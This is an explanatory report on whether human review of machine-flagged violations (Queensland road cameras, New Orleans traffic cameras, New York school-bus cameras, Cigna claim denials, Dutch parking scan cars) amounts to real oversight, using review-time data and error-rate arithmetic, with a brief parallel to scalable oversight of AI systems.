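# When human confirmation of machine-flagged violations stops being real oversight

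## How flag-and-confirm review works

In flag-and-confirm review, a machine flags people who have probably broken a rule, and an official then decides whether each of them has. Public bodies use it against violations such as speeding, illegal parking and benefit fraud. They rely on machines for the search because no office could employ enough people to watch every road or read every claim. They leave the decision to an official because imposing a fine or a debt is an exercise of public power, and somebody should be accountable for it. Whether the official's review prevents mistakes depends on details of the work that vary considerably between systems.

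A *flag* is a machine's classification of a case as a probable violation, sent to a person for a decision. *Confirmation* is the reviewer's decision that the flag is right, which leads to a fine, debt or other sanction. The *approval rate* is the share of cases sent to reviewers that they approve. The *override rate* is the share of machine verdicts that reviewers reject. When every case is a flag, the two rates add up to 100%. *Rubber-stamping* means approving cases without an examination that could have changed the result.

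AI safety researchers face a version of the same problem. They use the term *scalable oversight* for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work is too large or too hard to check unaided. These methods can also end with a person accepting or rejecting a machine's proposal, and that decision protects nobody if the person would have accepted the proposal regardless of its merits.

### From the camera to the notice

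A well-documented example comes from the Australian state of Queensland, which in July 2021 began using roadside cameras to detect drivers holding a phone and drivers or front passengers without a properly worn seatbelt. It began issuing fines that November. The company Acusensus supplies the cameras and their software, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. The privacy consultancy IIS Partners described how the system works in two assessments, the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment Report and Independent Review* (2022) and the department's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024). As of May 2024, a case went through the following stages.

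1. **Sensor.** Radar triggers the camera as a vehicle passes. The law requires three pictures, which Brown and Raj (2026), in *Harnessing AI*, list as one of the number plate, one of the driver's head and upper body from a shallow angle, and one of the lap from a steeper angle. The camera lights the scene with infrared, so the pictures are in shades of grey.
2. **Flag.** Software inside the camera looks for a possible offence. Where it finds none, the system deletes the pictures. Where it finds one, it produces a close crop that conceals which vehicle it is.
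3. **First human check.** A reviewer at the vendor looks at the cropped picture and either releases the case or rules out an offence, in which case the vendor deletes the images.
4. **Queue.** A daily automated transfer carries the released cases to the transport department's database. Staff of the Queensland Revenue Office, which administers the state's camera fines, open them in a web application called the Incident Adjudication Portal.
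5. **Decision.** The portal fills in details from the vehicle register, and staff can look there for seatbelt exemptions. The Revenue Office then carries out two rounds of human review. By law an authorised person may serve a notice on somebody whom they reasonably believe to have committed the offence.
6. **Notice.** The portal generates an infringement notice, and a contractor prints and posts it.
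7. **Objection.** The recipient has 28 days to pay, transfer the fine to another person or dispute it in court, according to the Queensland Revenue Office's *About fines in Queensland*.

Other systems replace the camera with a parking scanner or a comparison of two databases, such as benefit claims and tax records. The stages follow much the same order.

The vendor's staff do most of the human reviewing, according to the 2024 figures. Their check is easy to overlook because the Queensland Government's public explanation, *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*, describes the suspect image as passing from the AI to the Revenue Office, where an authorised officer reviews it.

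### What became of 208.4 million assessments

The Queensland Audit Office published those figures in *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). The percentages in the last column are calculated from the report's rounded counts.

| Stage | Who decides | Cases in 2024 | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | AI software | 208.4 million assessments | 1.3% |
| Vendor | Vendor's reviewers | 2.7 million assessments | about 5% |
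| Revenue Office | Two officials per case | 137,000 potential offences | about 83% |
| Notice | – | 114,000 fines | – |

Nearly all of the drop from 2.7 million cases to 114,000 fines happened at the vendor, whose reviewers rejected about 95% of cases. The two officials at the Revenue Office then rejected roughly 23,000 of the 137,000 that reached them, or one in six. The AI can assess the same photograph once for a phone and once for a seatbelt, so the 208.4 million figure is a count of assessments, not vehicles. The fines include some that the state later withdrew.

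Judging by these numbers, the Queensland reviewers do not seem to approve everything the machine sends them. The vendor's low approval rate is partly by design. The Queensland Audit Office explained that the large volume of vendor reviews lets people check more of the AI's assessments while its accuracy improves. A camera set to flag on slight suspicion will produce many flags that a person can dismiss at a glance. The counts do not measure how well reviewers handle the harder cases, which still look like offences after the easy ones have been dismissed.

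### Three quantities

To find out whether review prevents wrong fines, one needs three quantities that the table does not contain:

- *f* is the share of flags that are wrong, in the sense that the person committed no violation.
- *d* is the share of wrong flags that the reviewer rejects. This is the *detection rate*.
- *r* is the share of right flags that the reviewer rejects, whether by mistake or because the evidence is unclear.

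Wrong flags that survive review make up *f*(1−*d*) of all flags. Right flags that survive make up (1−*f*)(1−*r*). The share of issued sanctions that are wrong, known as the *false discovery rate*, is therefore

*f*(1−*d*) / [*f*(1−*d*) + (1−*f*)(1−*r*)]

Suppose a machine produces 1,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong, so *f* is 10%. A reviewer who rejects 60% of the wrong flags and 5% of the right ones lets through 40 wrong cases and 855 right ones. About 4.5% of the resulting fines are wrong, less than half the share without review. If the reviewer instead rejects only 5% of the wrong flags, so that *d* equals *r*, 95 wrong cases and 855 right ones go through, and 10% of the fines are still wrong. The reviewer has cancelled 50 fines without making the rest more reliable. The same is true whenever *d* equals *r*, because the formula then reduces to *f*.

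Based on this arithmetic, the rest of this report treats review as oversight to the extent that it stops wrong flags, so *d* matters more than the presence of a person. But *d* has to be read together with *r*, because an official who rejected every case would reach a detection rate of 100% and enforce nothing. A mistake counted in *r* lets an offender off, while a missed wrong flag punishes somebody who did nothing. An override rate combines correct and mistaken rejections, so an approval rate alone cannot reveal *d*.

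How high *d* has to be also depends on *f*, because even very accurate reviewers pass on many errors when most of the flags they see are wrong. If, purely for illustration, 95% of the 2.7 million flags at the vendor's stage in Queensland were wrong and the vendor's reviewers rejected 99% of those, some 26,000 wrong flags would still have gone on to the Revenue Office and made up nearly a fifth of its caseload.

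Additional reviewers can catch wrong flags that the first one misses, and Queensland has a second and a third. If two reviewers each catch 60% of wrong flags and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%, because both miss only 40% of 40%. That condition is hard to meet. Reviewers who look at the same picture and apply the same rules will tend to miss the same things, and a second official who knows that a colleague has already approved the case may look less carefully. A very short look also leaves little chance of catching anything that isn't obvious. The number of human review points, which IIS Partners put at three for the programme in 2022, therefore gives at best an upper limit on the protection.

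### What Queensland has checked

The Queensland Audit Office criticised the transport department's risk management for the cameras, but treated human review as one of the controls already in place. Since September 2024 the state's AI governance policy has required agencies to assess the ethical risks of each AI system they use, including unfair outcomes and unclear responsibility. A year later the department had not fully assessed these risks for the cameras. It had relied mainly on the privacy assessments, which covered only some of them. It had not checked whether the programme's governance met the new policy, and it kept no central record of where it used AI. iTnews reported that the department intended to start using the state's standard risk assessment by the end of 2025.

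The department audits the AI's results every week, holds quarterly performance meetings with the vendor, and regularly audits the vendor's reviewing. The weekly audit tests whether the AI's results are consistent with human assessments. This is useful for improving the camera, but it cannot reveal human errors because it treats the human assessments as correct. Reviewers' yes-or-no decisions are also used to train the AI, according to the 2022 assessment by the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads. If reviewers regularly confirm a certain kind of wrong flag, the software learns to produce more of them, and agreement between the AI and the reviewers increases.

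In 2022, IIS Partners recommended a study, over time, of how accurate the quality-assurance adjudicators' decisions were. In its 2024 assessment for the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads, it found quality-assurance arrangements but no such study. Brown and Raj likewise found no public data on how often the Acusensus system flags a violation where none exists. Without a figure for *f* or for *d*, nobody outside the programme can calculate what share of the 114,000 fines was wrong.

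The share is probably not negligible, at least for seatbelts. Brown and Raj point to many published infringement images in which glare, clothing or hair hides the belt. They say that a reviewer who cannot see the belt going over the shoulder treats it as lying under the arm, and the driver receives a fine. This account is hard to check because the state has not published the "business rules" that the vendor's reviewers follow. If it is right, it matters a good deal, because nearly three-quarters of Queensland's seatbelt fines are for wearing a belt incorrectly. A reviewer who followed the rule could still confirm wrong flags, and more time or care would not help. The published images are a poor sample, though, since people who feel wronged are the most likely to post theirs.

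Some errors fall outside what the reviewer is asked to decide. GovTech Review's *Fault uncovered in camera detection program* (2023) reported that between November 2021 and August 2023 the system wrongly applied double demerit points for passenger seatbelt offences, and that a small number of people lost their licences as a result. Officials had reviewed the pictures in these cases, but only to decide whether they showed an offence. The fault was in the penalty applied afterwards, and an analysis of offences already issued revealed it. Medical exemptions caused a different problem. At the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025) on the audit, the committee's chair, James Lister, recalled constituents who had for years kept a doctor's letter in the glove box to show to police officers. Drivers cannot show the letter to a camera, and the state now wanted a new form instead.

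That leaves the objection as the last chance to correct a wrong fine, and objecting is expensive. The seatbelt penalty is 1,251 Australian dollars and four demerit points. Drivers can request a review online, but Brown and Raj note that seatbelt notices do not mention this option. Going to court usually means two appearances, possibly far from home. The prosecution may also bring in the vendor's engineers at a cost of 8,000 to 12,000 dollars, which a driver who loses could have to pay. Queensland law presumes that the camera was working correctly. One driver, whose case the civil liberties group QCCL took up, complained that nobody could tell from the photograph whether the passenger was wearing a belt. According to QCCL's *Camera Detected Enforcement for Seatbelt Offences*, a magistrate told her that the photograph was evidence of the offence unless she could prove the camera faulty.

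Under such conditions many people will pay whether or not the flag was right. The *overturn rate*, the share of contested decisions that are later reversed, covers only those who persist, and even they do not always get a ruling on the pictures. *Queensland's seatbelt fines deserve a Robodebt warning*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, describes prosecutors dropping contested cases at the last minute, so that the court never heard the drivers' complaints about the camera system.

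## How long reviewers spend on each case

The Queensland counts record what reviewers decided, not how long each decision took. A quick decision can still be right, but a short review limits what the reviewer can check, and therefore how many wrong flags the reviewer can catch. Few agencies publish review times. In New Orleans, however, the city's inspector general, an independent watchdog, has twice calculated them from the computer records of the city's traffic cameras.

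### Timestamps in New Orleans

New Orleans set up a programme in 2007 to fine drivers caught on camera speeding or running red lights. The New Orleans Office of Inspector General's *Management and Operations of the Traffic Camera Safety Program* (2020) examined the fines, which the city calls citations, for violations in 2016 and 2017. The office's *Management and Operations of the Traffic Camera Safety Program Follow-up Report* (2026) did the same for violations in 2024.

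As in Queensland, a contractor screens the recordings first. In the earlier period, its staff watched the video to confirm red-light violations and used an algorithm to verify speeds. The contractor, now called Verra Mobility, then looks up the vehicle's owner and sends the case to the police. Officers working overtime check that the vehicle matches the registration record, that the lane and plate number are correct, and that the photos and video show a violation. If an officer approves the case, the contractor prints and mails the citation.

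The system logged when an officer approved or rejected a case, but not when the officer opened it. The evaluators therefore estimated each review time as the time between an officer's consecutive decisions. If an officer decided one case at 10:00:00 and the next at 10:00:08, the evaluators counted the second review as eight seconds, including the time the case took to load.

| Time since the officer's previous decision | 2016 | 2017 | 2024 |
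|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 86% | 88% | 92% |
| 10 seconds or less | 47% | 58% | 68% |
| 5 seconds or less | 11% | 23% | – |
| 3 seconds or less | 1% | 5% | 23% |

In 2017, officers spent three seconds or less on each of about 21,000 citations. In 2024, when the city issued over 300,000 citations, they spent that little time on around 70,000.

The method cannot measure long reviews, since an officer who logs in and then takes a break also produces a long gap, so the evaluators drew conclusions only about unusually fast ones. A gap can also make a review look shorter than it was, because an officer might open several cases in separate browser windows, examine them all, and approve them in quick succession. Some officers had worked this way on older, slower computers, and the contractor had asked them to stop. The evaluators looked for long strings of rapid decisions in the 2016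 and 2017 data and found them throughout. They thought it unlikely that an officer was reviewing ten cases at once, but still described their figures as "rough rather than precise". For 2024 they concluded that multiple windows were unlikely to explain so many fast reviews.

Two other changes may explain part of the trend. The police got new computers in 2018, so part of each gap in 2017 was probably loading time, and the time officers spent looking at each case may have fallen less than the table suggests. The mix of cases may also have changed, because the city has since concentrated its speed cameras almost entirely in school zones, and speeding cases may be quicker to confirm than red-light cases. Neither change explains how an officer could complete the required checks in three seconds.

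### The minimum time for a full check

The videos lasted 12 seconds, so an officer who decided within 10 seconds cannot have watched a whole video at normal speed. The officer also needed time to compare the plate with the registration record. A full check takes at least as long as the evidence takes to play or read. This minimum is lower where reviewers see only photographs, as with Dutch parking fines.

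This minimum applies mainly to confirmations. A reviewer can reject a case after finding one problem, such as an unreadable plate, but has to check everything to confirm it properly. The 2024 percentages are for issued citations, all of which an officer had confirmed.

Reviewers can sometimes decide a case without looking at all the evidence. A photograph of a car in the middle of a junction under a red light may be enough. In a speeding case the officer has to rely on the radar and the contractor's calculation anyway, and a practised reader can compare two plate numbers in a few seconds. But reviewers need the video for other questions, such as whether a car came to a stop, which is hard to tell from a still picture. According to the city official in charge of hearings at the time of the first study, one of the most common reasons for dismissing a citation was that the car had pulled slightly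 into the crosswalk before stopping to turn right on red.

Short reviews limit how many errors of this kind reviewers can catch. Suppose the evidence that clears a driver appears only in the last two seconds of the video. If 68% of wrong flags get 10 seconds or less, reviewers will catch at most 32% of them, however observant they are. The limit would be higher if reviewers slowed down for doubtful cases, but something earlier in the case would have to make them doubt it.

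### How an hourly quota permits three-second reviews

When the evaluators first looked, under police policy, officers were to review an average of 40 to 60 citations an hour (60 to 90 seconds each) and never more than 70. Police and contractor staff told the evaluators that a minute per citation was reasonable, or 30 to 40 seconds for an experienced officer.

In May 2019 the police raised the minimum number of citations an officer had to review each hour from 45 to 60, and set the maximum at 80. The city said it wanted to increase output and reduce how long citations waited. The new maximum is higher than the old one, which the traffic commander had defended as a protection against errors and exhaustion. The new range still leaves 45 to 60 seconds for each citation, but most citations in 2024 got far less.

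The quota governs the hourly total, not the time spent on each case. An officer who spends five seconds on each of 70 cases meets the quota in just under six minutes and has 54 minutes left. A report of hourly totals would not distinguish this officer from one who spread the 70 cases evenly over the hour and gave each about 51 seconds. The New Orleans Office of Inspector General similarly concluded that the new controls may have limited how many citations officers reviewed per hour, but not how quickly they reviewed each one.

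The quota therefore did not force officers to decide in three seconds. Neither study establishes why they decided so quickly. One possible reason is that, at the time of the first study, rejecting a case created more work than approving it. Officers had to give a reason for each rejection, and the police department's Compliance Division then reviewed every rejected case, but nobody re-checked approvals. This guards against wrongly rejected flags but does not raise the detection rate.

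### Re-checks and dismissals

After the first study, a supervisor began occasionally re-checking a random sample of approved citations. In 2024 the sample was roughly 100 out of more than 300,000, or 0.03%. The evaluators did not report what the supervisor found, but even if all 100 were correct, an error rate of up to about 3%, or 9,000 citations, would be compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level.

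The evaluators counted about 300 citations, or 0.1% of the total, that the programme later dismissed for reasons such as "No Violation" or "Plate Identified Incorrectly". At first sight, this suggests that the fast reviews did little harm, and the evaluators thought that most of the citations reaching the police were probably accurate.

But the figure is closer to a minimum than to an error rate because, like an overturn rate, it largely leaves out drivers who pay without objecting. It could also be missing some contested cases, since 19% of hearings on 2024 citations had no recorded outcome.

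The low figure is also weak evidence that the police review worked, because the contractor had removed many bad recordings before officers saw them. In 2017 the cameras recorded 641,705 incidents, and only 63% of them ended in a citation. If few wrong flags reach the police, few wrong citations will result even if officers catch none of them.

The number of dismissals reveals little about how many wrong flags officers catch, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, 0.5% of 300,000 flags are wrong and officers approve every flag, so they catch none of the errors and 1,500 drivers are wrongly fined. In the second, 2% of the 300,000 flags are wrong and officers catch 75% of the errors, which also leaves 1,500 drivers wrongly fined. If one in five of those drivers obtains a dismissal, the city records 300 dismissals in both cases.

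Spending longer on each case would not catch some errors. At the time of the first study, school-zone cameras followed the calendar of the Orleans Parish School Board, although many charter, private and parochial schools kept different dates. Drivers therefore received fines for exceeding a school-zone limit that was not in force that day. An officer who watched all 12 seconds of the video would still have confirmed these violations. The city usually found out about the errors when a driver phoned to complain.

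### School-bus cameras in New York State

Some US school buses carry cameras that record drivers who pass while the bus is stopped with its stop arm out. In several parts of New York State, the company BusPatrol supplies the system, and technicians decide whether each recording shows a violation. The Long Island newspaper Newsday obtained the Town of Hempstead's review records for 8 and 9 June 2023. Over 20 hours, three technicians reviewed 3,963 potential citations and approved 99% of them. One technician approved 2,590 and dismissed none.

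Even if that technician worked for the full 20 hours, the average was less than 28 seconds per case. At the busiest, the technician approved seven cases in a minute, or one every eight or nine seconds, though the videos can last ten seconds. School-bus cases are also more complicated than red-light cases because the reviewer has to determine where the car was when the bus stopped, whether the stop arm was out and the lights were flashing red, and whether an exemption applies, such as for a road divided by a median. The minimum fine is $250, of which the town receives 55% and BusPatrol 45%.

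Thomas Didone, a retired police traffic director who later managed programmes for BusPatrol, told Newsday that the most efficient reviewers could handle at most two or three cases a minute. He said he had never seen a 99% approval rate. The town's spokesman declined to answer questions about review times and called it "shameful and disingenuous" to vilify a child safety initiative.

Dutchess County, whose contract served as a model for Hempstead's, told Newsday that reviewing a case takes 20 seconds to one minute. A 2022 county resolution put a technician's workload at 105 to 210 cases a day, while the Hempstead technician averaged almost 1,300.

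The figures from Suffolk County, also on Long Island, are in some ways more troubling, because reviewers there seem to have had enough time. In November 2021 the county's busiest technician reviewed 5,781 tickets at a little over 30 an hour, or nearly two minutes each, which is enough to watch a ten-second video several times. The technician rejected five, less than 0.1%. The county's technicians together approved 96% of 18,139 tickets that month, which implies that the others rejected about 6% of theirs. Perhaps the busiest technician received unusually clear cases. If not, either that technician approved tickets that colleagues would have rejected, or the colleagues rejected valid ones.

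A review time below the minimum rules out a full check, but a longer one doesn't prove that a full check took place. The technician who averaged two minutes per case may have worked in bursts, like the officers in New Orleans, or left cases on the screen while doing something else. Someone can also watch a whole video without paying attention to the detail that matters, and attention may fade over a long session.

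### Batch denials at Cigna

The shortest reported review times come from health insurance. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in March 2023, used internal company documents to report that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

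The process is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it medically necessary. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they do not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by the company, who can approve the denial. Former employees said that medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One of these doctors put the time for a batch of 50 at ten seconds.

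At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. The counts for individual doctors also suggest very short reviews, without relying on that average. A spreadsheet showed that one medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even if the director had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, each claim would have received less than ten seconds.

The reviews were hasty because thorough review was expensive. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with screening by a nurse and review by a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it made more sense to pay the claim for a cheap test. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the development of PxDx, said that making doctors review each rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more of them. A thorough check would therefore have removed much of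 the reason for denying these claims. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared, and estimated in one company document that only 5% of patients would appeal.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed Cigna's denial of his $350 claim for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no previous deficiency. An outside reviewer then examined his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid more than seven months after the test.

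Cigna disputes most of this account. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as simple sorting technology, without algorithms or AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. According to Cigna, the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code. It also says it pays 94% of the claims automatically. Cigna Healthcare (2023) defended the process in a July press release, three days after patients filed a lawsuit.

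The 94% figure concerns claims that no medical director had to examine. For the other 6%, oversight depends on whether the doctors could have changed the result. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which each side summarised its case for the court, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". By that description, the doctors see much the same codes as the software. They could notice that the software had misapplied the policy, but would have little basis for judging whether a particular patient needed the test. The outside reviewer in van Terheyden's case, by contrast, had the medical record.

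The courts have not settled how long the doctors took. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), issued in March 2025 by the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, found that three of the six named plaintiffs had no claims denied through PxDx. Cigna had submitted a declaration that each such denial produces a separate letter and that none existed for these three, and the plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but, as MLex's *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI* (2025) reported, allowed the claim that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty by entrusting medical decisions to an algorithm. A claim under California's unfair competition law also survived for some plaintiffs.

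Another plaintiff left the case through a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) on 12 August 2026, so two plaintiffs remained. Later that month the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties were sharing witness interviews with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. They proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October 2026 to represent all affected patients, and that Cigna reply by 11 January 2027. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

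### When flags arrive faster than reviewers can check them

An agency can calculate in advance how much time its reviewers will have for each flag. If λ flags arrive per working hour and *n* reviewers share them, the reviewers can spend an average of at most 3,600*n*/λ seconds on each. If a full check takes *t* seconds, they can complete at most 3,600*n*/*t* full checks per hour. If λ exceeds that number, they cannot fully check every flag.

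Two reviewers who each need 60 seconds for a full check can handle 120 cases an hour between them. If 150 flags arrive each hour, they have only 48 seconds for each case. If they still spend 60, the backlog grows by 30 cases an hour. After 16 working weeks of 40 hours, it reaches 19,200 cases, which is four weeks' work. If cases expire after four weeks, one in five will expire unopened from then on. To prevent this, the reviewers could shorten each check to 48 seconds, or the agency could hire a third reviewer or set the machine to flag fewer people.

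When a case expires, an offender goes unpunished, the agency loses a fine, and the expiry shows up in its records. Shorter reviews harm the occasional person who did nothing wrong, but nobody can see that reviews have become shorter unless they analyse the timestamps. An agency that monitors only its backlog and deadlines will therefore tend to end up with shorter reviews.

Something like this may have happened in New Orleans. The city must mail a citation within 30 days of the violation or of identifying the vehicle's owner, whichever is later, and never more than 60 days after the violation. For 2016 violations, it mailed over 42,000 citations, or 17%, more than 30 days after identifying the owner. For 2017 violations, fewer than 1,400 citations missed that limit, even though the total had risen by almost two-thirds, from about 253,000 to 415,000. Over the same period, the share of cases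 decided within ten seconds rose from 47% to 58%. The New Orleans Office of Inspector General did not publish the hours that officers worked, so extra overtime may account for part of the improvement in mailing times.

By 2024 the city had almost eliminated late citations, issuing fewer than 100 that year. It issued 79% of citations within two weeks of the violation, up from 57% in 2017. Reviewing 300,000 citations a year would take police 5,000 hours at one minute each, but only about 830 hours at ten seconds each.

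A deadline could also explain the two-day rush in Hempstead. The offences took place between 10 and 16 May, so the technicians reviewed them 23 to 30 days later. In Suffolk, a BusPatrol technician told the county's auditors that cases expire if they are not reviewed within 30 days of receipt. Newsday could not establish whether this deadline contributed to the rush in Hempstead.

Abolishing the deadlines would also create problems. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration recommends sending notices within two weeks, partly so that drivers still connect the penalty with what they did. In New Orleans, notices went out so slowly that some drivers collected several fines before they learned of the first, and city attorneys sometimes dismissed the extra ones.

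Agencies have more control over the number of flags. In February 2019 New Orleans lowered the speed at which its cameras recorded a violation, from 6 to 4 miles per hour over the limit in school zones and from 10 to 8 elsewhere. The higher hourly quota followed three months later, though the two decisions may be unrelated. The city also switched off 36 cameras that year, so the net effect on the queue is unclear. But a lower threshold normally produces more flags, which leaves reviewers less time per case unless the agency adds staff.

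## What a remote reviewer can see: Dutch parking fines

More time per case helps reviewers only if the file contains something that could change their minds, and in Dutch parking cases it may not. At least 40 Dutch municipalities use scan cars, which photograph the number plates of parked vehicles and check whether anyone has paid. A person then decides on each fine, usually from the photographs alone. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2026), studied nine of these municipalities in *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving*, without naming them.

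### From the scan to the button

A scan car can check 1,200 parked cars an hour, according to one supplier. The driver switches the cameras on and off with paddles on the steering wheel, because they would otherwise also photograph oncoming traffic. Software reads each plate, and the car's computer looks it up in the National Parking Register, a database of the permits and payments recorded for each plate. The system deletes the pictures if it finds a valid parking right. Otherwise, it sends the plate and the photographs to the municipality or, in six of the nine, to a company that runs parking enforcement for it.

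The flag therefore means that the register held no parking right for the plate as the software read it. A Dutch parking fine is legally a demand for unpaid parking tax plus the cost of collecting it, which was up to €78.80 at the time of the study. Some drivers whose plates are missing from the register owe no tax, so a flag does not always indicate a violation.

Where review is fully remote, the reviewers work in a closed office. Each case appears on screen as several photographs and the plate number that the software read. The software often adds the plate's history of fines or parking, and the colour and model of the car registered to it. The reviewer then decides whether to fine, and clicking the button for a fine issues it. Employers set no time limit, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites a report by the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 that reviewers get through dozens of images a minute.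 Each case has several images, so this figure does not directly give the time per case, but it suggests a pace not far from that of the New Orleans police.

### Errors that leave no trace in the file

An officer on foot can walk around the car, look through the windscreen and see whether someone is carrying boxes to it. A remote reviewer has only still pictures taken in passing. The errors the authority describes differ in what it would take to notice them.

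| What went wrong | What the remote reviewer sees | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| The driver is loading or unloading | A parked car without a parking right | A visit while the loading continues |
| The driver is waiting for a passenger | A parked car without a parking right | A visit before the car leaves |
| A disability card lies behind the windscreen | A windscreen, perhaps with no legible card | A look through the windscreen |
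| The software misreads a dented plate | A plate number that belongs to another car | The registered colour and make |
| The municipality failed to save a permit holder's new plate | A parked car without a parking right | The permit file, or a run of repeated fines |
| A computer system was down during the scan | A parked car without a parking right | A later check of the register |

Disability cards are particularly hard to check remotely. A card belongs to a person, who may travel in different cars, so the register does not normally link it to a plate. The photographs sometimes show the card, and an open boot may suggest loading. But when they show neither, a reviewer will reach the same decision after five minutes as after a glance.

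The detection rate *d* equals *v* × *a*, where *v* is the share of wrong flags whose file contains some visible sign of the error and *a* is the share of those that the reviewer notices. If 40% of wrong flags have a visible sign, a perfect reviewer catches 40% of all wrong flags, and a hurried one who notices half the signs catches 20%. Longer reviews, better training and a second reviewer at the same screen all raise *a*, but only different evidence raises *v*. The authority did not measure either quantity, so the 40% is an illustration.

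### Three forms of review

According to the main text of the study, four of the nine municipalities do the human check entirely remotely, three send an officer to the car only in doubtful cases, and two always send one. A table in the annex instead lists five as fully remote and four as sending an officer when a case is unclear, so it is uncertain whether any of them visits every car.

Sending someone to the scene in doubtful cases probably helps with blurred pictures and half-visible cards. But the reviewer has to judge from the file whether a case is doubtful. A sharp photograph of a van with nobody near it gives the reviewer no reason to send anyone, even if the driver is upstairs delivering a washing machine. The visits will therefore tend to miss errors that don't show in the file, which are the ones the municipality most needs them to catch.

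An Amsterdam city spokesman said that staff manually check every scan flagged as unpaid, using photographs of the plate and the surroundings, and that an inspector goes to the car if there is doubt. The city still upheld 66% of objections, according to figures that the broadcaster NOS obtained from the four largest cities. Utrecht and Rotterdam upheld 75% and The Hague 37%, as reported in the magazine LINDA.

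An officer who visits every flagged car is better placed than a remote reviewer. The officer receives the flag on a phone or tablet, inspects the car and checks the register again before deciding. This can reveal a disability card, a delivery in progress or a payment that reached the register after the scan. It does not help if the register is wrong, because the officer consults the same one. The officer also arrives some time after the scan car, when a short delivery may already be over.

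The argument for visits rests on this reasoning more than on data, since Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published no comparison of error rates between the three forms. Visits also take a lot of staff time. At the national average of one fine per 75 scans, a car that scans 1,200 vehicles an hour produces at least 16 flags an hour. If each visit took ten minutes including travel, checking them would occupy nearly three officers. A municipality that bought a scan car to save staff therefore has a reason to keep reviewing flags remotely.

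### How a 0.2% error rate becomes 15%

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens estimates that 250 to 375 million scans a year nationwide lead to 3 to 5 million fines. Drivers object to between 500,000 and 750,000 of these, and about 60% of the objections succeed. The figures for fines and objections are rough, because the authority reached them by scaling up its survey to the 40 largest municipalities. Successful objections alone cancel about 10% of fines. The authority expects the true share of wrong fines to be higher, because some people who receive a wrong fine never object.

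The authority then used the survey averages to show how the same process can look almost perfect or rather poor. Out of 1,000 scans, 11 lead to a fine. Two of the 11 drivers object, and one of them succeeds. The authority assumed that one more driver was wrongly fined but did not object, which makes two wrong fines and nine right ones.

The *false positive rate* is the share of people fined among those who did nothing wrong. Here 991 of the 1,000 cars owed nothing and two of them got a fine, so the rate is 0.2%. This is the risk to a driver who has paid and parks on a scanned street. The false discovery rate divides the same two errors by the 11 fines, which gives about 18%. This is the rate that matters for judging the confirmation step, because it measures how far anybody can trust a fine.

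The authority puts the share of wrong fines at 15%, not 18%. It applied the 0.2% to 370 million scans, which gives roughly 750,000 wrong fines a year. It did not say what it divided them by, but 15% fits its national estimate of one fine per 75 scans. At that rate, 370 million scans lead to about 4.9 million fines, and 750,000 is 15% of them. One fine per 75 scans is 13.3 fines per 1,000 scans, compared with the survey average of 11, so the same two errors per 1,000 scans make up a smaller share of the fines.

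The gap between 15% and 18% is small compared with the other uncertainties. One of the two wrong fines is an assumption. Without it, the survey averages give 9%, and with two more wrongly fined people who do not object, they give 36%. The averages are also rounded to whole numbers, so the one successful objection per 1,000 scans could be anything between 0.5 and 1.5. The 15% mainly illustrates the arithmetic. The firmer finding is that around one fine in ten is cancelled after an objection.

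Municipalities use scan cars to persuade more people to pay. Suppose they succeed, and the number of real offenders falls from nine to four per 1,000 scans, while the process still produces two wrong fines. The false positive rate stays at 0.2%, but a third of the fines are now wrong. Reviewers would have to get better at rejecting wrong flags to keep the false discovery rate from rising.

According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, municipalities often treat the accuracy of the plate-reading software as the accuracy of the whole process. The study reproduces an example list of what a municipality can require its parking contractor to report. It includes the scan car's average speed, the number of scans per hour and the number of fines issued remotely, but not the number of fines that later turned out to be wrong. To estimate the false discovery rate properly, a municipality would have to investigate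 a sample of fines that nobody contested.

All of these rates are for fines that a person had already confirmed. DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) understandably attributed the errors to the scanners, but it left out the reviewers. The authority did not publish how many flags reviewers reject, so we cannot calculate what share of wrong flags they stop.

### What counts as a wrong fine

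Part of the difference between cities comes from how they treat drivers' own mistakes. Amsterdam in particular sometimes cancels a fine out of leniency, for example when a driver paid but entered the wrong plate number. These cases count as successful objections even though the flag was technically correct. The authority's figures have the same problem, since for some municipalities they include fines cancelled for other reasons.

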